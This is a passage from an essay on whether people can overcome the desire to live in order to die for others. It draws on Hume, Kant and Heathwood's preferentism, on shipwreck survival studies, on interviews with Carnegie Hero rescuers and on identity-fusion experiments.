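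The man's uncertainty doesn't prove that he can overcome his desire to live. Someone who isn't sure whether he will clear a wide ditch may jump and find that he can't. But if the man on the gallows doesn't know that he will fail, he can't use his inability as a reason not to try, and at most it could excuse him afterwards.

### Reason and the passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought that reasoning tells us what is true and how to get what we want, but that we act only because we want or fear something. If he is right, knowing that you could save two people by giving up your place in a lifeboat won't move you to do it unless you care about them.

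People can care about others more than they want to live, so the survival claim gets no support from the idea that staying alive is everyone's strongest desire. Hume, who didn't share that idea, wrote that it wouldn't be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Reason doesn't rank these outcomes, so what people do depends on which concern is stronger.

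Hume also noticed that the strongest feeling isn't always the most violent one. A settled concern for others may be so calm that we mistake it for reason. He said people show strength of mind when calm feelings like this prevail over violent ones. On his view, a woman who says she overcame her terror because she knew what was right may be describing a contest between two feelings.

In his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not according to what you choose, and said that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. By that definition you can jump from the boat even if you don't care about the strangers at all, since you would jump if you chose to. The definition is probably too broad, because a man with a severe phobia of snakes would pick one up if he chose to, but he may be unable to make that choice.

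Kant makes a stronger claim, that the man threatened with the gallows could refuse to lie even if all his desires favored lying. No example can settle whether Kant is right, because anyone who refuses may have wanted to be honest, or at least not to be a coward. But the argument from inability fails on either Kant's view or Hume's, because both allow that people can choose death, though they disagree about what makes someone choose it.

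### Doing what you most want

People often reply that anyone who dies for others is only doing what she most wants. On this account, Kolbe wanted Gajowniczek to live more than he wanted to live himself. That may be true, but then the desire to live isn't always a person's strongest desire, and the second premise of the argument from inability is false.

People usually give this reply for a different purpose, to show that self-sacrifice is secretly selfish. But psychological egoism, the theory that everyone ultimately seeks only their own good, doesn't follow from the claim that people do what they most want, because people can also want what is good for others. Your desire for the strangers to live, for example, is a desire for their good.

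An egoist may answer that you really want to avoid feeling guilty. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death releases her from the work. It is hard to see what she hoped to gain for herself. A rescuer who expects to die has even less to gain, since she gives up 40 years of life to avoid guilt that would probably have faded. The egoist can always suppose some other selfish motive, but then nothing anyone did could count against the theory. Such a theory also wouldn't explain why Liviu Librescu held a classroom door shut while his students escaped through a window, and Fan Meizhong ran out ahead of his own students.

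A more serious problem arises for philosophers who think that a person's good is getting what she wants. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses a puzzle that Mark Overvold raised in 1980. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the agent does it voluntarily, knows what it involves, and ends up worse off than she could have been. If she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants. If she also knows all the relevant facts, some versions of the theory imply that what she most wants is best for her. On those versions, she isn't worse off, so self-sacrifice is impossible by definition.

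Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has no money, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and live happily. Nearly everyone would say that the father sacrificed himself, but the theory implies that he did what was best for himself.

Heathwood keeps the idea that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, but measures it by how well each possible life would satisfy the desires the father would have *in that life*, rather than by which life he prefers when he decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the father would have lived another 30 years, each satisfying 10 more units of desire than it frustrated. His disappointment about his sons would have subtracted 60 units in total, leaving 240. If he dies, his wish for their education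 comes true, which adds 50 units, but dying frustrates other desires, which subtracts 10 and leaves 40. He prefers to die because he now cares most about his sons, but dying leaves him 200 units worse off.

Someone could know these figures and still choose the smaller total, because people often know what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when they put off going to the dentist. Heathwood also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between a life of luxury that she will enjoy while everyone else is miserable and a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the toil, even though she can see that luxury would satisfy far more of her desires.

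Overvold's own solution was to count only desires about oneself. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If you care enormously about your child's success or your team's victory, and it happens, something has gone well for you.

Heathwood's solution still has a strange consequence in some cases. It implies that a mother sacrifices nothing by dying to save her drowning child if her life would never again have been worth living had she let the child drown, though he would say that we can still admire her. That may be acceptable, but the theory also implies that dying to save two strangers is best for a man if he wants to save them so intensely that this one desire outweighs everything he would want in the next 40 years. This is harder to accept, because most people would think he had lost 40 years like anybody else. It seems to be a reason to doubt that a person's good consists only in getting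 what she wants, rather than a reason to doubt that people can sacrifice themselves.

### Who survives a shipwreck

People can choose to die for others, but how often they do is a separate question. Many people's idea of how passengers behave on a sinking ship comes from the *Titanic*, where 70 per cent of the women and children survived but only 20 per cent of the men. In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) compared the *Titanic* with 17 other disasters between 1852 and 2011. The 18 disasters involved more than 15,000 people. Women survived at a clearly higher rate than men on only two of the ships, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, which Lord Coleridge mentioned when he sentenced the *Mignonette*'s sailors.

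Elinder and Erixson studied who survived shipwrecks. Excluding the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, which earlier researchers had studied, about 18 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men survived. Children seem to have had the lowest survival rate. Crew members were nearly 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and seven of 16 captains survived. Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave.

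Even the two exceptions are less impressive than they seem. Women made up only 1.4 per cent of the *Birkenhead*'s passengers, so saving them first took up few places in the boats. On the *Titanic*, the captain ordered that women and children go first, and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Men who stood back may therefore have been trying to avoid being shot rather than sacrificing themselves.

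But survival rates don't show what people chose to do. Men were usually stronger and more often able to swim, and the crew knew the way out. A man who spent ten minutes helping others up a ladder and then swam to safety is counted the same as one who pushed past them. In the fullest analysis, women's survival rate relative to men's was about ten percentage points higher when the captain ordered that women and children be saved first. This suggests that leadership matters a great deal, though only five captains gave the order, and their ships may have differed in other ways.

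People have helped each other in other emergencies too. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of research on how crowds behave, mentions a crush at a concert by The Who, in which men tried to help women more than women tried to help men, and a nightclub fire in which old and infirm people got more help than the able-bodied. It adds that people often stay to help those they know, even at some risk to themselves. So although the shipwrecks may show that most people won't die for strangers, we can't conclude from them that people are incapable of it.

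### Rescuers who didn't stop to think

The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save someone they have no responsibility to protect. *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) collects press interviews in which 51 of these people explained their decisions. Christine Marty, a student who had rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

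Volunteers rated each explanation on a scale from 1 (a fast, intuitive decision) to 7 (a slow, reasoned one). For comparison, other volunteers rated accounts by ordinary people who had trusted their intuition or thought a problem through. The last column gives the percentage of accounts in which a computer program found words associated with holding oneself back.

| Accounts | Average rating | Accounts with words of restraint |
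|---|---|---|
| 51 medallists | 2.6 | 13.5% |
| 25 people who followed intuition | 2.8 | 8% |
| 25 people who reasoned carefully | 6.2 | 40% |

To test whether the rescuers had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how long each rescuer could have waited before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and rescuers who had more time did not describe their decisions as more deliberate.

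All these accounts come from survivors recalling a frightening event to a journalist. Some may have said they acted on instinct because it sounds modest. The accounts also leave out people who thought about it and stayed on the bank, because the Fund gives them no medals. Thinking may have stopped some people and persuaded others to go in who then described the decision as instinctive, but we can't tell from the interviews.

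These rescuers also did not choose certain death. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016, or about 13 per cent, died in the attempt. That is a very large risk to take for a stranger. Under Scheffler's formula with M at 10, a 13 per cent chance of death counts as 1.3 lives, so you could refuse the risk when only one life is at stake.

Such people may be unusual for their unselfishness rather than their impulsiveness. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* tested 554 people, including 27 Carnegie medallists and members of five other groups who had made rare sacrifices for others. It measured selfishness, fearlessness and impulsive decision-making, and found that unselfish traits characterised all six groups.

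### Dying for your own side

People who feel completely at one with a group may be especially willing to die for it. Psychologists call this feeling identity fusion and measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I am one with my country." *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez et al., 2014) reports seven experiments with Spanish students, which used two imaginary situations that closely resemble the rescue case and the threat case. In one, a train is about to kill five Spaniards, and you can divert it onto yourself. In the other, the train is about to kill you, and you can survive by calling over five Spaniards, who will come to help and die in your place.

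When the researchers asked 41 students which choice was more moral, 90 per cent said it was dying. But when they asked 622 others what they would do, only 31 per cent said they would divert the train onto themselves, and about half said they would die rather than lure the five people to their deaths. So the students generally thought morality could still favour dying when their own survival was at stake, though many said they wouldn't choose it. Some of those who wouldn't divert the train may have thought that dying was morally good but not required, but that is a poor defence of luring five people to their deaths.

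In a smaller experiment with 85 students, the researchers also asked how strongly people agreed with statements such as "I want to live more than anything else." The answers had no detectable connection with whether people chose to die, but people's devotion to protecting their group did predict their choices. This fits Hume's picture well, because the people who chose death seemed to want to live as much as anyone but cared more about something else.

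Two later experiments used the situation in which you can survive by luring others. The table shows the estimated percentage of people who would choose to die, for those who feel fairly weakly and fairly strongly united with Spain.

| Situation | Weak unity | Strong unity |
|---|---|---|
| Five victims, no time limit | 49 | 68 |
| Five victims, ten seconds to answer | 7 | 100 |
| One victim | 32 | 80 |
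| Five victims | 57 | 76 |

The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. Hurrying people made those with strong feelings of unity more willing to die and the others much less willing. Raising the number of victims from one to five made many people with weak feelings of unity willing to die, but had no significant effect on those with strong feelings.

When Swann and colleagues asked students to think aloud about diverting the train, the few with weak feelings who chose to die tended to say that five lives were worth more than one. Those with strong feelings talked about their distress for the five and how quickly they knew what to do.

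*Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* says that fusion leads to costly acts because it blurs the distinction between helping the group and helping oneself. An egoist might argue that people like this therefore aren't really sacrificing themselves, but a soldier who feels that he and his regiment are one still dies when he throws himself on a grenade, even though the regiment survives.

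These choices were all imaginary, and it is easy to say on a questionnaire that you would give up your life. Feeling at one with Spain also had no effect on people's willingness to die when the five victims were foreigners. Later work extends the idea beyond nations. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* describes people who feel this unity with values such as freedom and democracy, and *What Sustains Wars* argues that fighters are especially prone to costly sacrifices when they share sacred values with a group that feels like family.

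Moral belief seems to matter less. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* reports six studies in which fusion was a better predictor than moral conviction of people's willingness to fight and die for a cause.

### What overcomes the desire

These results count against the hope that people will give up their lives because they recognise a greater good. The rescuers mostly say they didn't deliberate, and the students who were readiest to die were just as ready to do it for one person as for five. So people can overcome the desire to live, but they often do so out of loyalty or a habit of helping, and neither motive reliably leads them to serve the greater good. For example, someone acting on such a motive may swim out to save one person when she could have thrown a rope to two.

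Rand and Epstein suggest that rescuers act from a habit learned in everyday life. Helping friends and colleagues usually benefits the helper in the long run, so it becomes automatic, and people then help even when it may kill them. If that is right, it explains only where the habit came from. It doesn't show that the rescue is an error, as a critic could claim on the grounds that a good rule was applied in the wrong place. A person who learned to be honest because it was good for business doesn't make a mistake when she tells the truth to her own disadvantage.

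Deliberation can also help people overcome the desire to live. The students with weak feelings of unity were about seven times as likely to choose death when they had time to think. People who die for others don't always act on impulse, either. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death to win the status of political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days. He and the others were intensely loyal to one another and to their cause, so reasoning wasn't their only motive, but they had plenty of time to reconsider. In Plato's account, Socrates also discussed with Crito whether to escape, and decided to stay and die.

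Thinking done long before an emergency can also affect how someone acts in it. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* examines accounts by men who confronted a knife attacker near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Steven Gallant, called what he did instinctive. Another, Darryn Frost, said he had trained himself while growing up in South Africa to stand up to people who attacked others, and had taught himself to "override" his fear when someone needed help. Aristotle thought that being fearless in a sudden alarm shows more courage than being fearless in a foreseen danger, because people can prepare for a foreseen danger by reasoning but respond to a sudden one from the character they already have.

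On that view, a person who believes she ought to be willing to die for strangers, but doubts that she would, can work on her fear in advance. She can't make herself brave at the moment the boat overturns, but she might have joined a lifeboat crew ten years earlier. This also limits when inability excuses someone. If a trained lifeguard freezes, we may reasonably say that he couldn't help it. If he freezes because he skipped every drill, he may have been just as unable to move, but he is partly to blame for that.
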